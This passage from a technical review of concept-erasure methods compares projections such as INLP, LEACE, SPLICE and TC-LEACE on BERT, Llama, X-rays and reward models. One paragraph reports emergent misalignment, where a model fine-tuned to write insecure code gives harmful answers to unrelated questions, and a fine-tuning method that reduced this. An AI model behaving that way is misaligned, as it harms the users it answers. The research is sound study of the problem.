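The random control has also proved fragile. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiments on BERT for three grammatical properties: a word's role in the sentence, its fine-grained part of speech and its coarse part of speech. The table gives BERT's accuracy (%) at predicting words, which was 94.12 with nothing deleted. In each cell, the first number is the accuracy after deleting the property, and the second is the accuracy after deleting the same number of random directions.

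| Method | Role in sentence | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7.05 / 12.31 | 12.31 / 56.47 | 61.92 / 89.65 |
| INLP, repeated | 8.74 / 4.67 | 14.60 / 4.86 | 72.95 / 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 / 93.98 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 86.87 / 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 / 93.71 | 70.96 / 94.01 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

In the repeated study, deleting random directions did more harm than INLP for two of the three properties, so by the original rule there was no evidence that BERT used those two properties. In these cases INLP had applied 779 and 765 projections to a representation with only 768 numbers, so little of the representation can have survived. Mean projection and LEACE deleted between 12 and 45 directions. Deleting that many random directions hardly mattered, and deleting the property always did more harm. With these two methods, adding the true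 labels back restored accuracy to about 97% for every property, but with INLP it restored accuracy to only 87% for a word's role.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that the drop now reflects the missing property. Their results rule out indiscriminate damage as the explanation, but not targeted damage to correlated features, because a difference between group averages, like a probe, can partly align with a direction the task uses.

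Other evidence suggests that BERT does use parts of speech. When Elazar and colleagues deleted this information and hid each word that BERT had to predict, it made the kind of errors we would expect from a model that had lost grammatical information. It replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Of 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, BERT filled 200 with nouns or verbs before the deletion and 3,982 afterwards. Accidental damage to other features would less obviously produce this pattern.

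A more direct control would be to run the same deletion on a model known not to use the property. Researchers can get such a model for tweet classification by training on tweets that all share one value of the concept, but it is hard to see how they could train a language model on text with only one part of speech.

### How far the results reach

The theorems assume a frozen encoder, linear classifiers, binary labels and maximum-margin training. The experiments relax several of these assumptions by using ordinary training losses and letting adversarial training change the whole encoder. But they cover only two removal methods, models from 2018 and 2019, and datasets of at most 10,000 examples. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any other method based on a probe will fail in similar ways. It is not known how often larger models meet the theorems' conditions.

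Shauli Ravfogel, one of INLP's developers, has disputed the practical importance of the problem. In a comment on the LessWrong post *A mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*, he cites Kumar and colleagues and accepts that such constructions exist, but says the methods are "effective in practice". He adds that researchers can check how robust the deleted directions are, citing the amnesic probing experiments as an example.

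How well INLP works seems to depend on how strongly the concept correlates with the task. In Ravfogel and colleagues' test on tweets, INLP reduced accuracy far more when sentiment correlated with dialect. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues' clean MultiNLI classifier avoided the collapse only at κ = 0.5, where the concept and the task label are uncorrelated. People usually want to remove a concept because it correlates with the task, so the cases in which INLP does little harm are often those in which removal is less needed.

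## Can a better projection avoid the damage?

A projection harms performance on the main task when the direction it deletes partly overlaps with the one the model uses for that task. Researchers have looked for directions with less overlap and for less harmful ways to delete the same direction.

### Finding a cleaner direction

*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) jointly fits one set of directions to predict the concept and another to predict the task, and requires the two sets to be at right angles. If the gender direction were (0.71, 0.71), as in the biographies where that was the widest-margin probe, the occupation direction would have to be (0.71, −0.71). Male surgeons at (1, 1) and female nurses at (−1, −1) would then score zero on occupation. They make up 900 of the 1,000 people, so this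 pair of directions fits badly. A joint fit is pushed towards (0, 1) for gender and (1, 0) for occupation.

However, the method assumes that the directions are at right angles. If the true directions overlap, at least one estimate must be wrong. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters also point out that this and similar methods give up linear guardedness to keep more task information. That tradeoff seems reasonable if the aim is to remove only concept-causal features.

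*Deep Concept Removal* (2023) uses a separate dataset to define the concept. While a network learns its main task on the usual data, linear adversaries at several layers try to predict the concept on the separate dataset, and the network learns to make them fail. If the concept doesn't correlate with the task in the separate dataset, task features don't help the adversaries. But somebody has to collect that dataset, and for the race of a tweet's author, finding suitable examples may be nearly as hard as writing edits. Balanced data don't guarantee success either, since Elazar and Goldberg balanced their tweets and new probes still found what their adversaries had missed.

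### Protecting the task during the deletion

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters keep linear guardedness and add protection for the task. Their method, SPLICE (later papers call it SPLINCE), looks for a linear map P that meets two constraints:

P Cov(z, c) = 0 and P Cov(z, y) = Cov(z, y)

Here z is the representation, c the concept label and y the task label. LEACE meets the first constraint. The second keeps the covariance between the representation and the task label unchanged. Among the maps that meet both, SPLICE uses the one that changes the representation least. A solution exists unless the representation's covariances with the concept label and with the task label share a direction.

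We can try this on the representation (m, p), where m is the task label, p is the concept label, and the two agree in 90% of examples. Its covariance is (0.8, 1) with the concept and (1, 0.8) with the task. LEACE turns the first number into m − 0.8p, and SPLICE turns it into (m − 0.8p)/0.36. The table shows the results for examples with m = 1, and the ΔProb of the clean classifier that reads only the first number.

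| Method | First number if p = 1 | First number if p = −1 | Average for m = 1 | ΔProb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| LEACE | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| SPLICE | 0.56 | 5 | 1 | 0.36 |

SPLICE restores the average, as its second constraint requires, but does so by multiplying LEACE's numbers by 2.8. The clean classifier now depends on the concept slightly more than it did after LEACE.

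The example also illustrates the researchers' theorem, mentioned earlier, that projections deleting the same directions lead to identical predictions once we refit an unregularised linear classifier. In the example, the outputs of LEACE and SPLICE differ only in scale, so a new classifier can use a weight 2.8 times larger on LEACE's output. In general, an invertible linear map turns one such projection's output into the other's. SPLICE can therefore make the surviving task information easier to use, but it can't recover anything that LEACE destroys.

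Under the theorem, a better projection can still help in two situations. One is refitting with a penalty on large weights, which favours a representation with a large task signal. The researchers tested this by training BERT to tell professors from other people on *Bias in Bios*. They varied how strongly profession correlated with gender in the training data and tested on data without the correlation. As the correlation grew, SPLICE kept higher accuracy than LEACE and mean projection, both overall and for the worst-performing combination of profession and gender. It had the same advantage when they removed information about a comment's language from a toxic-comment classifier.

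In the other situation, the model stays frozen. The researchers gave Llama language models prompts about professions and measured what made "he" a more likely next word than "she". Each profession had a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They wanted to remove the stereotype and keep the fact. The table shows the factor by which a one-unit increase in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", so 1 means no effect.

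| Model | Stereotype: before | LEACE | SPLICE | Fact: before | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed most of the effect of stereotypes, and SPLICE kept more of the effect of facts. But in the two Llama 2 models, SPLICE increased the effect of facts by more than half. This may be the same kind of amplification as in the (m, p) example.

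Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters also used Winobias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun refers to someone whose occupation fits or contradicts the stereotype for the pronoun's gender. SPLICE improved accuracy more than the other projections did in two of three Llama models, and helped most with sentences that go against the stereotype. It sometimes failed in the middle layers. They say they have no theory of when preserving the covariance should help.

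### When two features share a direction

SPLICE has to amplify because the directions it deletes and protects are so close together. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, work out the least amplification that any such map needs. Suppose that features A and B have directions with a cosine similarity of ρ. A linear map that deletes B's direction and leaves A's unchanged must lengthen some input by a factor of at least

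1/√(1 − ρ²)

In the (m, p) example, the two covariances have a similarity of 0.98, so the factor is at least 4.6. SPLICE achieves this minimum. It moves the unusual example (1, −1) to (5, 4), about four and a half times as far from the origin. At a similarity of 1 or −1, no linear map can delete one feature and keep the other.

The theorem is relevant to the assumption in Kumar and colleagues' proofs that the task and the concept occupy separate blocks of the representation. Real networks may not separate them this way. Samanta and colleagues studied small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them, so the features have to share those numbers. In 30 networks whose encoders placed A and B in opposite directions, LEACE reduced the detection of B to chance, but it also raised the average squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.044.

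The researchers imposed that arrangement, but networks can also learn it. When the encoder learned its own directions, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5% of 240 runs. The share was 48% at the setting where A and B were least likely to appear together. That setting also changed how often each feature appeared, so the rarity of the combination may not fully explain the higher share.

### Guarding the concept overall or within each task label

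Even with separate features, LEACE and SPLICE create conditional leakage in the first number of the (m, p) example, which previously had none. After the projection, no linear probe trained in the usual way can find the concept across all the examples, but anyone who knows that m = 1 can read it perfectly, because the first number is 0.2 for one value of the concept and 1.8 for the other.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* contains a proof that no choice of projection can avoid this problem. Suppose that 90% of the men in a dataset are surgeons and the rest are nurses, while 10% of the women are surgeons. Take any linear score that we might compute from the projected representation. If the representation guards gender within each occupation, male and female surgeons have the same average score, g₁, and male and female nurses have the same average score, g₀. The average for all the men is then 0.9g₁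 + 0.1g₀, and for all the women it is 0.1g₁ + 0.9g₀. The difference is

(0.9 − 0.1)(g₁ − g₀)

To guard gender overall, this must be zero, so g₁ must equal g₀. Surgeons and nurses then have the same average score, so no linear task signal remains. The same holds for any two different shares in place of 0.9 and 0.1. If task and concept are associated, a projection can therefore guard the concept overall or within each task label, but doing both removes the linear task signal.

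SPLICE keeps that signal by design, so it must leak the concept among examples with at least one of the task labels. Nonlinear methods can't avoid this problem either. The researchers prove that if a representation is fully independent of a binary concept but still carries information about an associated binary task, then it must depend on the concept among examples with the same task label. This conflict is well known in research on fair classification.

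Without any association, the two goals no longer conflict, but meeting one doesn't ensure the other. Suppose one number in the representation encodes gender for surgeons and a different number encodes it for nurses. LEACE removes only one direction for a binary concept, so gender will remain readable for at least one occupation.

#### Deleting only the differences within a label

The researchers chose the within-label goal and built a version of LEACE for it, called task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE). It computes the covariance between the representation and the concept separately for each task label and deletes the directions it finds, which number at most two when there are two task labels. Fitting the map requires the task and concept labels for every example, but the fitted map can be applied to any representation without them.

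In the (m, p) example, the concept groups differ by (0, 2) both when m = 1 and when m = −1. TC-LEACE turns (m, p) into (m, 0.8m). The task number m is unchanged, so the clean classifier gives the same predictions as before. The second number now contains only what the task label implies about the concept.

This is what we want from a method that removes concept-causal features. However, like other within-label comparisons, TC-LEACE would also delete any other difference between the groups, such as a surgeon's speciality.

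#### Chest radiographs

A hospital might want to share the representations of its X-rays so that others can learn to detect a collapsed lung, without revealing which patients have had a chest tube inserted to treat one. The researchers used 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. A collapsed lung was visible in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without.

The scores use the same ranking scale as Kiepura and colleagues, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The chest tube rows show the score of whichever attacker did better, a linear one or a small neural network.

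| What the classifier predicts | No projection | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, across all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the harm that LEACE did to the linear classifier, and left about as much information about the tube within each diagnosis as LEACE did. The errors after LEACE follow the same pattern as the 0.2 and the 1.8. Before the projection, the linear classifier found collapsed lungs more easily when there was also a tube. After LEACE, it found them much less easily in those cases, because the projection had weakened its scores for the typical combination. The neural network lost little with either method, so LEACE had mostly made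 the task information harder for linear classifiers to use rather than removing it.

Neither method gives strong privacy, since 0.77 is well above chance. Some of the remaining leakage is nonlinear, and some comes from applying the map to new patients. This second source is larger for TC-LEACE, which had to estimate one of its directions from only about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. A linear attacker did slightly better within each diagnosis after TC-LEACE (0.624) than after LEACE (0.606). When the researchers fitted the maps on the same images they released, the linear attacker's performance fell to about chance with TC-LEACE but not with LEACE.

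They also tested an earlier method for protecting medical images, which subtracts the overall average effect of the tube from every image that shows one. This method made the tube easier to detect within each diagnosis. For one encoder, the neural network's score rose from 0.803 to 0.946.

#### Pairs of facial attributes

To see how the results depend on the strength of the association, the researchers used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "heavy makeup". They tested 85 pairs of attributes, with one of each pair as the task and the other as the concept, and repeated the test with four image encoders.

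In the third of pairs where the task and the concept were most strongly associated, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused when the linear classifier had to compare people who differed in the concept. It made almost no difference in the middle third and did very slightly worse than LEACE in the weakest third, presumably because it deletes two directions where LEACE deletes one. Most of the pairs had weak associations, and the average benefit over all 85 was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. TC-LEACE is therefore useful mainly when the task and the concept are strongly associated, which is also when projection does the most damage.

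The proof also leads to a formula for estimating the harm from the original representations. On CelebA, the formula predicted most of the variation between pairs in how much LEACE hurt the linear classifier. Someone could use it to decide whether the harm from LEACE is acceptable before applying it.

### Why a probe at chance is weak evidence

People often check a projection by training a new probe and seeing whether it beats chance. On the radiographs, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, but LEACE guarantees that result, so it isn't evidence of privacy. Testing a nonlinear probe on new images is more informative, but it still doesn't separate what the representation reveals from what the diagnosis alone reveals.

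A more careful check compares the attacker with someone who knows only the diagnosis, who would score 0.886 at guessing which patients have a tube. The attacker scored 0.804 after LEACE, so the projection passes this check too. However, the representation still reveals something about the tube beyond the diagnosis, because the attacker scored 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, where knowing the diagnosis doesn't help.

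The overall score hides this because it compares every image that shows a tube with every image that doesn't, and only about a fifth of those pairs share a diagnosis. It also makes TC-LEACE look worse than LEACE (0.857 against 0.804), although the two leak about equally within a diagnosis. TC-LEACE scores higher because it keeps the link between tube and diagnosis, which anyone with the diagnosis could exploit anyway.

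*Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore recommends conditional audits, in which the attacker is nonlinear, is given the task label, and is scored separately for each label. A good average score could hide a label for which the concept is still easy to read. Even passing such an audit doesn't prove that the concept is gone, since a better attacker might still recover it.

### Removing nonlinear traces

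LEACE makes the averages of two groups equal, but the groups can still differ in how they spread around that average. On CelebA, a linear attacker that wasn't given the task label scored between 0.54 and 0.55 on new images after LEACE, depending on the encoder, while a small neural network scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

A model can use such differences in spread. Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Concepts Are Distributions*, took a model that describes photographs and replaced its internal activations for part of the picture, to try to make it report an object that wasn't there. The model named the object in 6.7% of cases when every replacement was a copy of a real object's average activation, and in 52.7% when the replacements also varied in the way real activations do. The second rate was about the same as with real activations.

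#### Matching whole distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for a projection after which the groups have the same distribution, not only the same average. They measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, which Veitch and colleagues used as a penalty. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and training finds the projection of that size which makes the groups most alike. The best version applies LEACE first.

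The method can remove nearly all the gender information that a nonlinear probe can detect, but it also makes occupation much harder to predict. On BERT's representations of the biographies, with 150 of 768 dimensions left, a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, where guessing gives 53.5%. Its accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. With 50 dimensions left, accuracy was 54.1% for both gender and occupation. Two earlier nonlinear methods gave occupation accuracies between 51% and 56% and left gender slightly easier to predict.

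Some of this damage is unavoidable. Occupation alone predicts gender with about 62% accuracy in these biographies, so a representation from which nobody can predict gender with more than 56% accuracy can't identify occupation perfectly. The same method did less damage on tweets in which race and sentiment were uncorrelated. A probe's accuracy at predicting race fell from 88.0% to 57.2%, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 70.2%, even though only 15 dimensions remained.

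A milder projection may be enough for fairness. With 250 dimensions, occupation accuracy was 70.1%. The gap between how well a neural network recognised men and women in the same occupation fell by about a third, and the gap's correlation with the share of women in the occupation fell from 0.84 to 0.13.

#### Staying close to natural representations

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, think nonlinear methods do damage by moving representations to places where no real input would put them. Their method trains a neural network to predict the concept, then finds the small change to each representation that would most affect the prediction. It keeps only the part of that change that lies along the directions in which the nearest representations of real inputs vary. It limits the size of each step, repeats the process, and trains a new network every eight rounds.

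The researchers tested it on 13 language models and three concepts: gender in the biographies, flattery of the user, and the safety of a response. For each of the 39 combinations, they also chose something to preserve, such as occupation, and limited how much accuracy a method could lose on it. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate a new neural probe was than a constant guess when the limit was three points. The best version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and a second, short projection that makes the groups' spreads more similar.

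| Method | Concept accuracy above guessing | Combinations within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 39 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 39 |
| MANCE++ without the restriction to natural directions | 9.8 | 30 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 37 |

The comparison with the unrestricted version supports the idea, though that version also used the same step size for every representation. Gender was the hardest concept, because it correlates with occupation. MANCE++ brought the gender probe to chance in only three of the 13 models with a limit of one point, but in 12 with a limit of five points.

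These results are much better than those from density matching, but they depend on a particular probe, which had only one size and was trained briefly. Avitan and colleagues say that their measurements are not guarantees. They also appear to have picked the best round using the same test data they report results on, which would inflate the results of any method that runs for many rounds.

Another reason for caution is that, if occupation is still almost fully readable, a strong probe should be able to use it to predict gender a little better than chance. If it can't, differences between men and women *within* occupations may be cancelling out the link between occupation and gender, as the 0.2 and the 1.8 do in the (m, p) example. The proof of the conflict covers only tasks with two labels, so it doesn't show whether the conflict holds for 28 occupations. A conditional audit would help to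 check this, but Avitan and colleagues measured gender only across all the biographies together.

### Does a projection hold during further training?

So far the encoder has stayed frozen. If training continues after we install a projection, the encoder may learn to store the concept where the projection doesn't remove it. Suppose we delete the second number in the toy encoder, which holds gender, and go on training to predict occupation. The encoder can still add half the gender number to the first number, which the projection leaves alone. Since gender helps to predict occupation, this change can reduce the training loss.

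Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, make this argument about encoders that compress images and sounds for transmission. They say a fixed projection can keep its geometric guarantee while the encoder sends private information through other directions. They therefore refit the projection every five rounds of training. They fit a separate projection for each task label, and the receiver predicts the label to choose which one to use.

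On CelebA, where the task was to detect a smile and the concept to remove was whether the person was male, the encoder trained this way kept 86.3% accuracy. Applying LEACE only after training gave 60.7%. On a second face dataset, the accuracies were 75.6% and 52.7%.

These results don't settle whether refitting is what matters. Eid and colleagues never trained an encoder behind a fixed projection, so they did not observe the bypass they describe. When they switched off all the privacy measures at once, including LEACE, an attacker's accuracy stayed at 55.3%, lower than always guessing the more common sex would have achieved, so there was little leakage for the measures to prevent. Applying LEACE afterwards also caused a surprisingly large loss, given that it reduced linear classifiers' performance very little on average in the tests with 85 pairs of attributes. One possible explanation is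 that the classifier had not adapted to the projected representation.

Training the encoder can also weaken a concept in the representation. Samanta and colleagues trained their small networks to stop outputting feature B. With the encoder frozen, B's output fell almost to zero, but restoring a single number, the output's bias, raised the score for detecting B from 0.504 to 0.820, so the feature had only been hidden. When the encoder was trained as well, restoring the bias gave a score of only 0.501, and the score of a linear probe on the representation fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible probes could still find traces of B.

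In those networks, B didn't help reconstruct the other features and interfered with them, so training favoured shrinking it. A spurious concept, by contrast, helps with the main task. Whether an encoder drops a concept or encodes it somewhere else probably depends on whether the concept's interference with other features outweighs its help with the task.

#### Projecting during fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) use projection to influence what a language model learns. Their method, in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, finds directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts and projects those directions out at every step of fine-tuning. It then removes the projection, so the finished model runs normally.

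If a projection hides the concept during training, the model should be less likely to learn a solution that depends on it. The clean classifier is trained on a single value of the concept for a similar reason. INLP and LEACE instead try to remove the concept from a model that may already depend on it.

One test concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Projecting out the relevant directions during fine-tuning reduced such answers about tenfold, without changing the training data or making the model worse at the task it was learning.

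Even with this projection, the encoder could in principle learn the concept again in other directions. Fine-tuning may make this less likely than training from scratch, because it is short and the model already has a direction for the concept. The method still depends on people recognising the right directions, and projecting out a direction that mixes the concept with the task would hide part of the task during training.

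## Can language models supply the missing edits?

The projections in the previous section find the concept from labels, because nobody could edit it in the text. A language model might be able to make those edits. Swapping words can't turn "home at last, so tired" into the tweet that an author of another gender would have written, but we can ask a language model to rewrite a tweet as though its author were different, or to put it into another dialect. If the rewrites are right, we can use augmentation, pairing losses and ΔProb even for a concept that no list of words expresses. The dialect experiments with GPT-3 described earlier were an early attempt at this.

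A language model first rewrites a text, following instructions about what to change and what to keep. A set of checks then discards the rewrites that fail. Finally, the classifier trains on the originals and the remaining rewrites, either as extra examples or as pairs that should get the same prediction.

### What a rewrite has to get right

A usable rewrite changes the concept, keeps everything that matters to the task, and adds no new pattern that the classifier could learn.

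A diffuse concept is hard to change without changing anything else. Language models learn about gender from text in which it correlates with many other things. A model that rewrites a female surgeon's biography as a man's might replace paediatric surgery with orthopaedics. The result would be a convincing biography of a man, but a classifier trained on such pairs would learn to ignore specialities as well as gender.

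If the language model leaves a recognisable trace in its rewrites, such as flawless spelling, that trace can do harm even if the rewrites are otherwise perfect. Suppose we start with 1,000 biographies in which gender and occupation agree 90% of the time, and add a copy of each with the gender changed. The predictive correlation κ is now 0.5 overall, but it is still 0.9 among the originals and 0.1 among the copies. A network that can tell originals from copies can guess the occupation from the person's gender in the originals and from the opposite gender in the copies, and be right 1,800 times out of 2,000. A pairing loss wouldn't prevent this, because each original would get the same prediction as its copy. On unedited biographies, the network would use gender as much as before.

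### Checking the edits

The best recent evidence for checking edits comes from aspect-based sentiment analysis. The sentence "The battery is excellent, but the screen is dull" praises one aspect of a product and criticises another, and a model has to judge each separately. A useful edit reverses the opinion of one aspect and leaves the others alone. Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, built a system called CAVE-ABSA to make such edits. It finds the words that express the opinion, rewrites only those, and repairs the grammar. It keeps a rewrite only if the target opinion has flipped, the other opinions haven't, the meaning is otherwise close, the edit is small, and the sentence is fluent and free of contradictions such as "poor and smooth".

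The first three columns of numbers in the table describe the edits, and the last gives a model's score on edited test pairs after training with the edits. All are percentages.

| Edits added to the training data | Target opinion flipped | Other opinions kept | Contradictions | Score on edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 62.8 |
| Opposite words from a list | 76.4 | 61.8 | 46.7 | 64.1 |
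| Prompting without the full checks | 84.8 | 64.2 | 14.6 | 68.7 |
| CAVE-ABSA | 92.4 | 91.1 | 4.6 | 74.6 |

Accuracy on ordinary sentences also rose slightly, from 87.2% to 88.4%. When Rafiuddin and colleagues dropped the check on the other opinions, the system flipped the target more often (94.1%) but kept the other opinions only 69.6% of the time. A rewriter tested only on whether the right thing changed will often change other things too. The full system's checks rejected almost a third of its candidates. The test pairs appear to come from CAVE-ABSA itself, which would favour the model trained on its edits.

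### Changing a prediction without changing the label

Many systems test an edit by checking whether a classifier's prediction changes. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes one called iFlip. A language model edits a text to give it a new label, and BERT classifies the result. If BERT doesn't predict the new label, the language model gets feedback and tries again. The feedback may be BERT's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced its prediction, or a written critique. The process stops at the first success because further attempts often undid it.

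The researchers then trained classifiers on edits generated by OLMo2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and tested the classifiers on ordinary examples and on edits written by people. The table shows accuracy (%) on film reviews and on natural language inference, where the training edits changed the hypothesis.

| Edits added | Reviews: ordinary | Reviews: edited by people | Inference: ordinary | Inference: edited by people |
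|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.93 | 50.09 | 40.87 | 33.85 |
| Written by people | 92.73 | 91.26 | 58.40 | 56.95 |
| A single prompt | 79.93 | 71.73 | 40.27 | 37.64 |
| iFlip, influential words | 91.33 | 90.30 | 40.33 | 35.83 |
| iFlip, written critique | 90.73 | 71.97 | 37.47 | 33.79 |

On reviews, the better version of iFlip nearly matched human editors. The classifier without edits had half as much training text, so some of the gain on ordinary reviews may come from the extra text. On inference, the edits barely helped, even though about three quarters of them had changed BERT's answer. On reviews, the two versions of iFlip changed BERT's answer in 97% and 98% of cases, but one version's edits were far more useful than the other's on the reviews that people had edited.

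The likely reason is that an edit can change a classifier's prediction without changing the correct label. If BERT treats "horror" as a sign of a bad review, an editor may be able to flip BERT's prediction by changing the genre. Adding the edited review to the training data with a new label then strengthens the correlation that the edits were supposed to break.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, found this problem when they tested three language models as editors in six languages. Between 73% and 92% of the edits to short texts changed a classifier's prediction of the topic, but the true topic often stayed the same. On inference, only 34% to 51% of edits changed the prediction. Sometimes the language models returned the text unchanged, contradicted themselves or answered in the wrong language. They also tended to add "not", as Joshi and He found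 human editors do. Training on the edits in all six languages raised accuracy on inference in English from 72.2% to between 73.5% and 74.6%, but lowered it in Swahili from 59.0% to between 55.2% and 57.7%.

In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to prefer edits that are both small and successful, which raised the success rate by an average of 12.55% relative to prompting. But an edit again counted as successful if it changed a model's prediction.

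This evidence only partly supports the original proposal. It shows that language models can make targeted edits and that good checks improve those edits. But each edit changes the task label, which is the opinion, the topic, or the relation between two sentences. The evidence doesn't show that a model can vary the race or gender of a tweet's author without changing the rest of the tweet.

Checking such an edit would also be harder. A reader can tell whether a revised review is now positive, but not whether a man would have written a revised tweet. An automatic check would need a gender classifier trained on labelled tweets, and that classifier might use task features, as the probes in INLP do. If the task were to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, and women mentioned other users more often, a rewriter could pass the check by adding or deleting mentions.

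*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) comes closer to the proposal, because its edits concern demographic information. An automated pipeline produced about 2,500 pairs of prompts, each labelled for whether the demographic information affects what a correct answer requires. These labels deal with the asymmetric pairs that caused trouble for Garg and colleagues. Where the information shouldn't matter, the method equalises the rewards across the two prompts and uses them to train a language model. The paper reports greater invariance on several forced-choice tests and no loss of response quality. However, demographic information stated openly in a prompt is much easier to change than a writing style that only hints at it.

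### Cancelling the rewriter's habits

Even a good rewriter makes changes that nobody asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) cancelled many of these changes when measuring a concept's effect. They studied reward models, which score a language model's responses and stand in for human judgement during training, to find out how much a property such as length or sentiment changes the score.

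Comparing the average scores of responses with and without the property mixes the property's effect with the effects of everything correlated with it. Comparing each response with a rewrite is better, but GPT-4o, which did the rewriting, also corrects typos. In one example, a film review full of typos began with a vowel and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. The comparison makes it look as if beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

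The solution is to rewrite the text twice. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is surely right. In general, write R for the score and Re(y, w) for a rewrite of the response y that gives the property the value w. For a response that has the property (w = 1), the estimate is

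R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

and for a response without it, the rewrites go in the opposite order. Averaging over many responses gives the effect of the property.

The proof that this works needs two assumptions. One is that the score is a sum, A(w, v) + B(u), where v is everything that rewriting leaves alone and u is everything that it may disturb by accident, such as spelling. The estimate for one response is then

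A(1, v) − A(0, v) + B(u₂) − B(u₁)

where u₁ and u₂ are the accidental features of the first and second rewrites. The other assumption is that these accidents follow the same distribution in both directions, so that B(u₂) and B(u₁) cancel out on average.

Reber and colleagues tested this by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. As they added more typos, the other two methods' estimates of the first letter's effect grew, while RATE's stayed near zero. They also applied RATE to several leading reward models. The models' preference for long responses looked much stronger in simple averages than in RATE's estimates, so some of the well-known "length bias" may come from how people measured it. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

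Errors that depend on the direction of the rewrite don't cancel. If a rewriter drops "Dr." whenever it makes a biography female and adds "Dr." whenever it makes one male, the two rewrites differ in title as well as gender. No formula can detect this, and Reber and colleagues accept that judging rewrite quality is ultimately subjective.

RATE also can't simply replace ΔProb. Random errors cancel in an average of signed differences, but they increase ΔProb because it averages absolute differences. A signed average can also be zero for a classifier that uses the concept, if the concept's effects on different examples have opposite signs and cancel.

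Double rewriting might also help in training. If the training set contains only rewrites and rewrites of rewrites, all the texts have much the same traces of the rewriter, so a network can't learn to treat gender differently depending on those traces. The drawback is that the network never trains on ordinary text.

### Generated pairs for reward models

Reward models offer a better test of the proposal, because several of the concepts people want to remove from them are matters of style. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. A word list could hardly capture vagueness. They used RATE's double rewriting to make pairs of responses that differed mainly in one of these features, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. The models' preferences conflicted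 with the majority human preference in 39.4% of cases.

Part of this comes from the training data. When only one of two responses had a list, people chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response showed the unwanted feature, asked GPT-4o to add the feature to the response people had rejected, and trained the reward models to prefer the other response. They mixed in ordinary examples to keep the data realistic.

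Conflict with human judgement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Conflict fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It increased for lists, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%. The researchers describe these increases as overcorrection. The reward models had previously favoured lists about as much as people did, and flattery less than people did.

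Overcorrection is a predictable result of this design, because the feature appears only in the rejected response of each new pair, which teaches the model to penalise it. Ordinary augmentation with concept edits would add the feature to preferred and rejected responses alike, so that it no longer predicted the label. GPT-4o also rewrites only the rejected response, so the model may learn to penalise GPT-4o's style too.

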